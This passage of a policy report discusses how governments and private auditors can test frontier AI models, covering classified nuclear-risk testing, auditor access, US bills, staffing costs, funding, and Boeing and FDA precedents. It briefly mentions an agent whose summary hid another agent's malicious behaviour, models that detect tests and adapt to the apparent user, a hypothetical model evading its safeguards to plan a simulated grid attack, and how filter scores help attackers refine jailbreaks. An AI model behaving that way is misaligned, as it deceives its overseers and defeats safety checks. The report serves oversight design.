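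4. NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic improved the classifier.

The artificial prompts let NNSA judge the classifier without reading users' messages and let Anthropic build it without reading classified files.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of all its labels were correct. Since every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, the share of harmful prompts in the test must have been about

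(1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 were harmless. The classifier flagged none of those 80, but its actual false alarm rate could still be almost 4 per cent. That would be far too high for real traffic, where very few people ask about bombs. On real traffic, the classifier did flag some harmless conversations about Middle East news. A second step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, cleared them.

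Secrecy creates a larger uncertainty. NNSA had to leave out of the list anything too secret for Anthropic to read. The published score shows how well the classifier recognises the signs that the agency could share, and only the agency knows how much it held back. Anthropic's account also omits what the year of testing found about the models, so outsiders can't tell how much weapons knowledge the models had.

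This is still the best published example of a job that needs a public body, because no private firm could have written the list without the government's help. But NNSA only had to do the secret part and condense what it knew into a document that others could use. If Anthropic, the company being examined, could read that document, a vetted private auditor could too.

Nuclear weapons may be unusual, because governments have guarded the design knowledge for 80 years. Most knowledge of biology and hacking is in journals, companies and universities. In those fields, a government's secrets are more likely to concern who is planning an attack and with what equipment. That information would help a tester choose realistic scenarios but is less necessary for judging the model's answers.

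The US government is nevertheless extending secret testing to other fields. The White House order of June 2026, for example, includes classified cyber tests. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May that agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

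### Private firms that already hold government secrets

Roughly 10,000 American companies have clearance to handle classified information. Contractors also run almost all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including the two that design nuclear warheads. Since these laboratories helped develop Anthropic's classifier, some of the government's experts probably worked for private organisations.

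Before a firm can get a clearance, however, a government agency normally has to sponsor it and confirm that it needs the information, and the firm's staff generally have to be US citizens. An auditor chosen by a developer can therefore use secret information about threats only if a public body agrees. The government controls access to these secrets whether the auditor is public or private, so the choice between the two is less stark than it seems.

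The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows how private assessors can work with information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings of weapon parts. Contractors that hold such material must meet 110 security requirements. For many contracts, a private assessor that the contractor chooses and pays must check compliance every three years. The assessor's staff undergo background checks that do not give them security clearances. A government team also inspects the assessor's own computer systems before it assesses contractors.

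CMMC is good evidence that private firms can audit security arrangements. The assessor checks who can open a file and whether the contractor encrypts it, and seldom needs to study its contents. Similarly, an auditor can check how a developer protects its model weights without holding a copy. But CMMC is weaker evidence for private testing of models' most dangerous abilities. At the programme's highest level, which adds 24 requirements to protect against more skilled attackers, government assessors carry out the assessments. Other officials inspect the systems where contractors keep classified information.

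The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does more of the work itself. It uses intelligence to write the "design-basis threat", a partly secret description of the attackers that every nuclear plant must be able to defeat. Its inspectors, often with hired cyber specialists, check each plant's computer defences against the NRC's rules and judge what they find. The public can usually learn whether the inspectors found a significant weakness, but not what it was.

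At least once every three years, the NRC also stages a mock attack on each plant. The industry supplies the attackers, and in 2004 its trade association gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the plants. Wackenhut could lawfully see the secrets, but vetting for secrecy didn't make it independent, because it had an obvious interest in the guards doing well.

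The two regimes differ partly because of the damage a leak could do and partly because of how many organizations need checking. Tens of thousands of companies need a check under CMMC, while the United States has fewer than 60 operating nuclear plants. Frontier AI has a handful of leading developers, so the volume of work is little reason for a government to hand its most sensitive tests to private auditors.

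It could still use a body between the two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres assess frontier models under the executive order. It objects that the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch a mistake. This is a fair criticism. Universities and non-profits run these centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, under contracts that restrict outside work. The centres have secure buildings and technical staff and don't rely on developers for money, but those that rely on defence contracts might hesitate to contradict the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of.

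### Why developers are wary of governments

A government that tests a model may also want to buy it, regulate it or use it for spying. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump then ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, the defence secretary labelled it a "supply chain risk", and the Energy Department, which ran the nuclear tests, began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic.

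Developers may also suspect that what testers learn will reach other officials. The NSA, for instance, also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it would have an understandable interest in a model that does this well. CAISI often receives models with some or all of their safeguards removed, and evaluators from across the government may join its tests. They bring expertise that CAISI lacks, but their involvement means more people can use a very dangerous version of the model.

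The executive order makes the government's access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. On paper, these cover the main worries, but the administration has kept the detailed framework secret. Convincing rules would limit use of the model to safety testing, log every use and keep the testers apart from officials who buy AI or conduct cyber operations. They should still let testers tell a regulator about a violation, because an audit has little value if its findings can never get the company into trouble.

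Few of these fears apply to a private auditor, which has no military, though it may work for the developer's rivals. A developer might therefore show a private auditor more than it would show a government. But a developer can also use its fear of the government as an excuse to withhold information, and it may complain about official access while selling its models to the Pentagon.

### Ways to show an auditor more

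How much an auditor needs to see depends on the claim it is checking. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks and study how a model reaches its answers. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and the developer's own test results. This material helps an auditor choose where to look, and much of it can be shared without giving access to the weights.

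*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Such access gives concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, works whatever the model's design, and lets an auditor easily repeat the questions. The two papers are compatible, because an auditor can show that a filter fails with one successful attempt to get past it from the outside, but needs much more information to show that it will rarely fail.

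Developers and governments can combine several ways of providing that information:

| Method | What it lets an auditor or reader establish | What it hides or makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Whether internal records match the developer's public account | Documents the auditor didn't know to request |
| Secure room with no outside connection | How a model answers secret questions | The questions and answers, from the public and perhaps the developer |
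| Restricted interface | Selected internals, such as how close a filter came to blocking a message | Everything the developer left out of the interface |
| Security clearance | Whether a test covers threats known to intelligence agencies | The auditor's reasons, which it may be unable to publish |
| Split report | The full evidence, for officials or the board | Most of the evidence, from everyone else |
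| Redaction | Most of the argument, for the public | Possibly the finding that matters most |

Testers can learn a lot about a safety filter through a restricted interface, without receiving a copy of the filter. Suppose a filter gives each message a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 70. A tester rewrites a question, and the score falls from 95 to 75. If the tester sees only that the filter blocked both versions, the change looks useless. With the scores, the tester knows to continue in the same direction. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to such scores, which helped them refine their attacks. The scores would help a criminal just as much, so the developer still has to control who sees them.

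The hardest case is when both sides have secrets to protect, as with NNSA's questions and Anthropic's model. The agency can bring the model into its own secure room, but the developer must then trust the agency with the model. Another option is a sealed computing environment, which runs one side's questions on the other side's model and releases only an agreed result, such as a score. Special hardware can prove to both sides which program it is running. A sealed environment suits a fixed benchmark, but it suits an expert much less, because the expert has to read each answer before thinking of the next question.

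Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Those members could check a secret training record and tell the others whether it supports the developer's claim. The rest of the team must trust them, so sending at least two would be wise. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. This is risky, since METR found that an agent's summary had obscured another agent's malicious behaviour. The auditor should at least be able to compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals.

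Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. These precedents show that confidentiality agreements can work when a leak would cost money. They are less reassuring when a leak could help someone make a weapon, because compensation would not undo the harm.

Whatever the method, the audit report should state what access the auditor had. Casper and colleagues consider this necessary for interpreting the result, and including it takes almost no effort. Readers can conclude little from "We found no dangerous ability" unless they know whether the auditor spent a month with the model's weights or an afternoon with a chat window.

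### When protection becomes obstruction

American legislators have tried to give auditors access while letting developers protect themselves. The table compares the Illinois law, SB 315, with the two kinds of audit in the federal FRONTIER bill.

| | SB 315 | FRONTIER, compliance audit | FRONTIER, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor may see | Materials it reasonably needs | Materials, records, staff and systems it reasonably needs | The same, on request |
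| Security rules the developer may impose | Open-ended; may restrict notes and copies | Open-ended; may restrict notes and copies | Must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |
| Must the report disclose limits on access? | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes |
| Can officials get the full report? | No explicit right | Unclear | Yes |

The bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed guarantees access to "materials" but mentions neither staff nor systems. An auditor could argue that it needs interviews to do its job, but a developer could reply that the law guarantees only documents. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives names both staff and systems and requires timely access.

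Both allow a developer to make compliance auditors work on its premises, restrict their notes and stop them from taking anything away. Each rule can be sensible on its own, but together they could ruin an audit. Suppose the auditor needs to read 4,000 pages at 40 pages an hour, and the developer opens the reading room for four hours a day over ten days. The auditor can read only 1,600 pages, or 40 per cent, even though the developer has technically withheld nothing. Without notes, the auditor will also struggle to spot that a figure on page 90 contradicts one on page 1,400.

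A ban on notes also makes an audit harder to inspect later, because inspectors judge it from the auditor's working papers. Illinois exempts such papers from public-records requests if they reach the state, but an inspector may have nothing to read if the developer has forbidden the auditor to keep any. It would be better to let auditors take full notes and store them at the developer's office, in a locked cabinet or on an isolated computer that only the auditor and a public inspector could open.

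Limiting what an auditor can learn on site needs a much stronger justification than limiting what information can leave the site, which usually protects a secret. The bill's rules for IVOs come close to this distinction by requiring narrow restrictions and disclosure of any material limit. But the only reasons they mention for a restriction are trade secrets and confidential business information, and a developer would also need to protect the public from leaked instructions for making a weapon. Congress could add public safety and national security as reasons, keep the requirement that restrictions be narrow, and apply the same clause to compliance audits.

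If a developer obstructs an IVO, the IVO can refer it to the attorney general. The bill's daily fines would also apply to a developer that unlawfully refuses access. This is a strong threat, but a lawsuit may take longer than the six months the IVO has to report. A technical official who could settle access disputes within a week would probably be more useful than a larger fine.

Redaction raises the same difficulty after the audit. Under the bill, the public version of an IVO's report may omit trade secrets, cybersecurity details and a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Judging those mechanisms is the IVO's main job, so a developer could try to redact the most important parts of the report. Officials can read the full report and can ask the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review a redaction, with a decision due in 30 days. The bill is unclear about compliance audits,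 because one clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted report while another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publishing.

Illinois is weaker on this point. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep a copy while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The law exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" state officials from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. Under the current wording, a developer could remove a damaging finding as a trade secret, and the officials who enforce the law might have no easy way to learn what the finding was. The state could fix this without storing any secrets by giving two or three vetted officials the right to read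 the full report at the developer's office.

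## Verification costs and the staff a public body needs

Two or three officials can read an unredacted audit report in a week, but testing a model can occupy a dozen people for a month. The staff time needed to check developers' claims therefore limits how much of the auditing a public body can do itself.

### Why some claims are expensive to check

A claim that a model scored 74 per cent on a benchmark is cheap to check, because an auditor can run the same questions again. A claim that the model cannot help an untrained person make a weapon is much more expensive to check, because even after many failed attempts, an auditor cannot fully rule out that another attempt would succeed and refute the claim.

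Repetition is part of the cost. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, testers need 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, they need 299:

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

Computers do most of this work, but experts have to read the transcripts and improve the model's tools between rounds. A poor set-up can hide one of the model's abilities no matter how often testers repeat the task.

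Good testers are scarce, and an audit may need several kinds. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team must include someone for every role on the development team, because the team can't audit work that none of its members understand. That seems excessive for a test of one ability, but about right for an audit of a whole company.

Human trials cost even more. Suppose 20 per cent of untrained people can complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 40 per cent can do it with a model's help. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 80 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. If the model raises the success rate to only 30 per cent, they need about 290 in each group, and every participant needs supervision and somewhere to work.

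Models that can detect tests add to all these costs. Transluce found that models may adapt to the apparent identity of the user, so a tester may have to repeat every task under several identities. Using five identities takes five times as many runs. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, so audit budgets have to cover both sampling and tests designed to find new problems.

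### What some tests have cost

Benchmarks are cheap to run. In 2025 Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, spent $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks. Tests of agents cost more because each task takes many steps. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, spent about $40,000 that year on 21,730 runs with nine models, or just under $2 a run.

Adversarial testing mostly takes people's time. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack one of its safety filters for a week. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000. At $100 an hour, that work would have cost $370,000, far more than the prizes.

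The cost of a human trial depends on how many people take part and what they are paid. For a 2025 study of how AI tools affect programmers' speed, METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to complete 246 tasks. The tasks averaged about two hours each, so the pay alone came to roughly $74,000. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, each participant had up to two days. Each group had only eight to ten people, enough to detect a very large effect but not a moderate one.

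The best figure from 2026 comes from METR's investigation at OpenAI, which used about $400,000 worth of model time for free. Using models to save human labour can therefore be expensive too.

Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people each part of an audit would need within one to three years, if the risks turned out to be high. The ranges, from early 2024, are for one new model or major update:

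| Task | People | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | 1–3 | 1 week |
| Collecting evidence on cybersecurity | 2–5 | 1 month |
| Expert adversarial testing | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Tests with scaffolding | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Studies of how people use the model | 10–100 | 1 month |
| Judging the results of all model tests | 3–20 | 1 month |

The specialists stressed how uncertain these numbers were, and a range from 10 to 100 is too wide to base a budget on. The difference between the first and third rows is more informative, because even at the low end, an expert adversarial test takes more than ten times as much labour as a benchmark run.

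### Staff in other industries

Stein and colleagues also estimated staff from the top down. They counted the people who do audit work at American regulators, divided by each industry's revenue, and multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry in 2024. For aviation, the calculation is

1,822 staff / $63 billion × $25 billion ≈ 723 staff

| Field | Staff counted | Industry revenue | Staff scaled to $25 billion, as published |
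|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36 billion | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63 billion | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185 billion | 100–200 |
| Accounting | 2 | $145 billion | Fewer than 30 |

They conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU may need hundreds of audit staff if frontier AI remains as critical and concentrated as they think. They call their figures rough approximations, and the table makes them look more precise than they are.

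The nuclear estimate is the least reliable. Dividing its inputs gives 100 staff per billion dollars, but the paper lists 66.67. Correcting this error raises the scaled figure to 2,500. The 36 staff it counts include people who check workers' fitness for duty and people who stage mock attacks on plants. Only 12 work on cybersecurity, and counting just those 12 lowers the scaled figure to about 830.

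The revenue figure is a bigger problem, because the $0.36 billion is what nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity, while the aviation figure is what manufacturers earn from aircraft. American nuclear plants sell very roughly $30 billion of electricity a year, and dividing the 36 staff by that amount lowers the scaled figure from 2,500 people to 30.

The aviation count has a similar weakness, because about 1,370 of the 1,822 staff belong to a division that mainly oversees airlines, pilots and repair shops. The other 452 check the design and production of aircraft, which is closer to testing a model, and that number scales to about 180.

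For accounting, the researchers counted two people at the SEC and left out the PCAOB's inspectors and other staff, who numbered roughly 900 in 2024. Including them gives a figure of about 155. A government that leaves audits to private firms but supervises those firms seriously may therefore need nearly as many people as one that examines medical devices itself.

These corrections leave a range from about 30 to several hundred. "Hundreds" is still a reasonable guess, but the comparison only weakly supports it.

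Repeating the calculation with today's revenue would make the estimate worse. If the industry's revenue were ten times as high, the aviation ratio would imply a staff of more than 7,000. But a developer that sells the same model to ten times as many customers doesn't need ten times as many tests for biological weapons risks. Stein and colleagues themselves note that an industry's size need not match its demand for audits. The number of models, how often they change and how many dangers they might pose are much better guides to that demand.

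### An example with 120 tests

A calculation can start from those numbers instead. Every input here is illustrative. Six developers each release four models a year, and a public body tests each model for five threats:

6 × 4 × 5 = 120 tests

Each test takes 12 people four weeks, or 48 person-weeks. The 12 people match Stein and colleagues' remark that one threat may need up to a dozen auditors. At 46 working weeks a year, the public body needs

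120 × 48 / 46 = 5,760 / 46 ≈ 125 full-time staff

The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Person-weeks | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,760 | 125 |
| Automation halves the labour per test | 2,880 | 63 |
| Developers release a model every month | 17,280 | 376 |
| Monthly releases, and automation halves the labour | 8,640 | 188 |
| Monthly releases, but eight of the 12 get a short check with a tenth of the labour | 6,912 | 150 |
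| Each test takes 100 people | 48,000 | 1,043 |

Automation is likely to help, since AI agents can already run tasks and sort transcripts. But the same technology lets developers release models faster, and in the example, monthly releases add more work than automation removes. Shorter checks for small updates look like the most practical way to reduce the work, as long as someone other than the developer decides which updates are small.

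The average also understates the staff needed in busy periods. Testing one model for all five threats at once takes 60 people, so 125 staff can handle two models at a time. If three developers release models in the same month, one model has to wait.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the rule would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Khan suggests a short extension as one alternative. This seems a fair compromise, because developers would still have a definite date, but a model would not go through automatically because CAISI was overworked.

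The 125 people would only run tests and judge results. The public body would need more staff to write new tests, supervise private auditors, protect secrets and manage the office. If these jobs added 50% to the headcount, the total would be 188.

### What the institutes have

AISI is probably the closest to this size. DSIT, the British department it belongs to, reports that AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. But AISI also does research on safeguards and other subjects, so not all of those staff could work on testing. It also took more than two years to test those models, whereas the example has 24 tested in one year.

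In its research plans, DSIT gave AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over the four years to 2030, this would raise the annual budget by half, to £90 million.

CAISI has much less. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. If an expert costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that pays for at most 33 people, with almost nothing left for computers. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a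 proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

The centre has other difficulties besides money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as tiny and without a permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, about as many as the example needs. But they include lawyers, economists and policy officials, and the office has a whole law to enforce. It buys some of its technical expertise from outside, and in 2025 it put out a tender worth about €9 million for help with risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

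Khan thinks the shortage of experts limits CAISI more than the shortage of computing, since running a model costs far less than training one. This is true of benchmarks. Long tests of agents are another matter. If each of the 120 tests used as much computing as METR's investigation, the bill would be

120 × $400,000 = $48 million

The 125 staff, at $300,000 each, would cost $37.5 million. A public body could well spend as much on computing as on salaries, unless developers let it use their models for free.

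A larger budget alone cannot easily close the pay gap between public bodies and frontier developers. AISI has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, and the ordinary American federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. Frontier developers often advertise research jobs at more than $300,000, plus shares. Some people will accept lower pay for a few years because the work matters to them or gives them early access to every developer's models. A public body should probably plan for staff to leave after two or three years.

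Many of the staff will come from developers and return there. Khan considers this almost unavoidable because the expertise barely exists elsewhere, and therefore wants rules that keep staff away from their former employers' models and delay their return to industry. These rules are necessary, but they make the jobs less attractive. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of accredited outside experts under standing contracts, which would help most in months when several models need auditing at once.

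Khan also asks why the United States should build a private market when there are only about five frontier developers. Her point is strong for annual audits of companies, since a public body could manage five or six of those, but weaker for tests of models, because the six developers in the example already generate 120 tests a year. She accepts that the volume could grow and that a mix of public and private assessment might then make sense.

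### Taxes or fees

A public body can get its money from taxes, from the developers it tests, or from both. Stein and colleagues recommend a mixture.

Funding the public body through taxes keeps it independent of developers but makes it dependent on the annual budget. A legislature can halve a small office's funding without much notice, perhaps because someone disliked a test. Taxpayers also bear a cost that a few rich companies create.

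Fees are common in other industries. American law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, which pay roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor. Makers of medical devices pay the Food and Drug Administration to review their applications. Such fees can give a regulator steady funding, but they may also give the industry influence. The FDA renegotiates its fee programme with manufacturers every five years and agrees to targets for how quickly it will decide on applications. Speed is a legitimate concern, but a regulator whose income depends on meeting deadlines has a reason to end a review on time even if questions remain.

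A fee for each test would be a poor choice for frontier AI because developers would have a reason to describe a new model as a small update, and the public body would earn more by testing more, whether or not the tests were useful. An annual levy that the law fixes in advance avoids both problems. The EU charges the largest online platforms such a levy, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide annual income. Meta and TikTok challenged it, and in 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had set out its method for calculating the levy in the wrong kind of legal act. A legislature that wants a levy should therefore write the formula into the law.

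If six developers shared a budget of $100 million equally, each would pay $16.7 million. That is 3.3 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million but only 0.17 per cent for one with $10 billion. It would be fairer to base the levy on revenue or AI spending and to use taxes to pay for research that benefits everyone.

Gifts from developers are the least attractive source of computing. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. This seems harmless for a laboratory that looks for disease outbreaks, but a body that audits those companies should have a legal right to the computing it needs, so that it does not have to worry about losing a gift.

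### Boeing and the 737 MAX

For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' engineers do much of its certification work. In March 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all of this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegation also seemed to work, as American airlines went from 2009 to 2018 without a major fatal crash.

The FAA originally appointed individual engineers who worked for the manufacturer but answered to the FAA on safety. A 2005 rule allowed it to delegate to a whole organisation. After Boeing came under the new system in 2009, it chose the employees who acted for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. An FAA office of about 40 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 people who did this work.

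The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. In 2016, late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The final version relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

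The FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It approved the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

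An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about Boeing's MCAS software to judge whether the company had assessed it properly. Key FAA staff had not understood how much the software had changed. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which led the agency to leave the software out of pilots' manuals and training requirements.

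A committee of the House of Representatives published its own investigation in September 2020. The committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees in this role who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

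However, an expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an essential part of it. The long run of safe flights partly supports this view. But a system that works well for ordinary parts can still fail on a new one that nobody at the regulator understands.

Congress kept delegation and changed its terms in December 2020. Under the new law:

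- The FAA approves each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act for it, and gives them FAA advisers to consult.
- Managers who put pressure on these employees risk fines.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them.
- The FAA may not delegate the approval of critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react.

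The law has not removed the pressure altogether. An expert panel it set up reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and lay-offs.

The Boeing case is strong evidence against letting developers certify themselves, because Boeing's engineers were internal auditors with public authority. It is weaker evidence against independent private auditors, who at least don't work for the company's managers. It also doesn't show that a regulator must repeat every test. The FAA did some of the work itself but delegated a part that later became dangerous, and it didn't notice the change.

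The MCAS case supports the claim that a public body needs enough practical experience to recognise which tests it should keep for itself. The late change to MCAS resembles giving an AI model a new tool after the main tests are over. A supervisor that had never tested such a model might not see why the change matters.

The FAA has since tried sharing a different task with Boeing, the final check of each finished aircraft. It took over this check from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019. Since September 2025, the FAA and Boeing have issued the airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, so FAA inspectors regularly see new aircraft and can compare their findings with Boeing's.

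A public body for AI could do something similar by testing a random quarter of cases itself and leaving the rest to private auditors. In the example, it would run 30 tests a year with about 31 full-time testers, roughly as many as CAISI's 2026 budget could pay. It would need more money for computing and for staff to supervise the other 90 tests, but far less than it would need to run all 120.

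## Who judges the findings and who can stop a model

However a government divides the testing, somebody has to decide what happens after a bad result. Suppose an auditor finds that a model can get past its own safeguards and plan a cyberattack on a simulated power grid in 6 of 40 attempts. Four separate acts follow:

- The auditor states the finding, including the tools and access it had.
- Somebody judges whether the risk is acceptable.
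- Somebody orders a remedy, such as a better filter, fewer users or withdrawal.
- Somebody publishes the result.

A private auditor can state the finding as well as anyone, but whether a 15 per cent success rate is too high depends on how much good the model does and how much danger other people should have to accept for it. The people who depend on the real grid can vote out a government, but they did not hire the auditor and cannot dismiss it.

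An order to withdraw a model also needs legal authority, which American courts are reluctant to let private bodies exercise alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A private auditor that decided whether a frontier model could stay on the market would probably face a similar objection.

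### Private reviewers at the FDA

The FDA has let private reviewers recommend decisions on medical devices since the late 1990s, but it makes the decisions itself. Most devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For many low- and moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer can send its application to an accredited private reviewer. Once the reviewer makes a recommendation, the FDA has 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for more information. Permanent implants and life-sustaining devices are not eligible for private review.

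Few manufacturers use this route. Miller, Blanks and Yagi (2023), in *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program*, report that its share of applications fell from 9.3 per cent in 2008 to 2.4 per cent in 2020. FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) gives more recent figures:

| Fiscal year | Applications accepted | Average days from private reviewer's receipt to FDA decision | FDA decisions within 30 days | Refusals after a favourable recommendation |
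|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77 | 158 | 87% | 4 |
| 2024 | 68 | 149 | 84% | 1 |
| 2025 | 67 | 141 | 71% | 4 |
| 2026, first half | 43 | 106 | 90% | 0 |

The FDA handles about 3,000 of these applications a year, so 67 is roughly 2 per cent. The private route isn't clearly faster. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's draft goal for 510(k) decisions is 128 days in 2028, falling to 112 in 2032. The average of 106 days for 2026 will probably rise, because 15 of the 43 applications were still pending and slower applications are more likely to be among them.

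The private reviewers recommended clearance for all 233 applications that left the process in this period. The FDA cleared 203 and refused 9, and the other 21 ended without a decision, mostly because the manufacturer withdrew. The reviewers may be lenient, particularly as manufacturers choose and pay them. But reviewers can also send a weak application back until the manufacturer has fixed it, and some manufacturers may give up before the FDA sees anything. We cannot tell these explanations apart from the figures. The FDA overruled about 4 per cent of the recommendations it decided on. If private auditors judged 120 AI tests a year and a public body disagreed equally often, it would overrule about five of them.

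The programme's main problem has been duplicated work. In a 2018 plan, the FDA admitted that it routinely repeated private reviews for many types of device, and set a goal that at least 85 per cent of applications would need no substantive second review by the end of fiscal 2021. Miller and colleagues find that second reviews instead became more common during the pandemic. In 2021 the agency also removed a reviewer that had misrepresented the identity and qualifications of the person signing its reviews. The FDA's draft commitments for 2028 to 2032 still include ending routine second reviews as an objective.

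This is partly because FDA staff can look up a device's history in confidential databases that the agency is not allowed to share with private reviewers. A public body that tests AI models would have a similar advantage, since it may know how competing developers' unreleased models performed on the same test.

The 2018 plan has a sensible way to reduce the duplication. The agency would repeat all of a new reviewer's early work, then check fewer applications as the reviewer built a good record, and return to full checks if that record worsened. This would work well for AI benchmarks, which an auditor might run dozens of times a year. It would work much less well for expert tests for catastrophic risks, because no auditor would do enough of them to build a reliable record.

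### From a private finding to a public order

The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives also separates the private finding from the public decision. If an IVO concludes that a very large developer's model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need their agreement, and can also act without a referral.

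| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination | A written finding that sets out the facts and reasons |
| Duration | At most 45 days | 90 days, renewable with a new finding each time |
| Developer's chance to object | Notice and time to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent; then a hearing on request | Review by a federal court in Washington |
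| Who learns of it | Congress, within three days | Congress and, with redactions, the public |

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is only a material chance of disaster, so a model that could help a terrorist today arguably qualifies even if no terrorist is planning an attack. An eager Secretary could therefore use the power often, while a reluctant one could insist that no risk is imminent until an attack is under way.

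### A disagreement about Larch's model

Suppose an invented developer called Larch makes the model that attacked the simulated grid. The IVO considers the risk imminent and refers the case. CAISI then runs the same test ten times, and the model fails every time.

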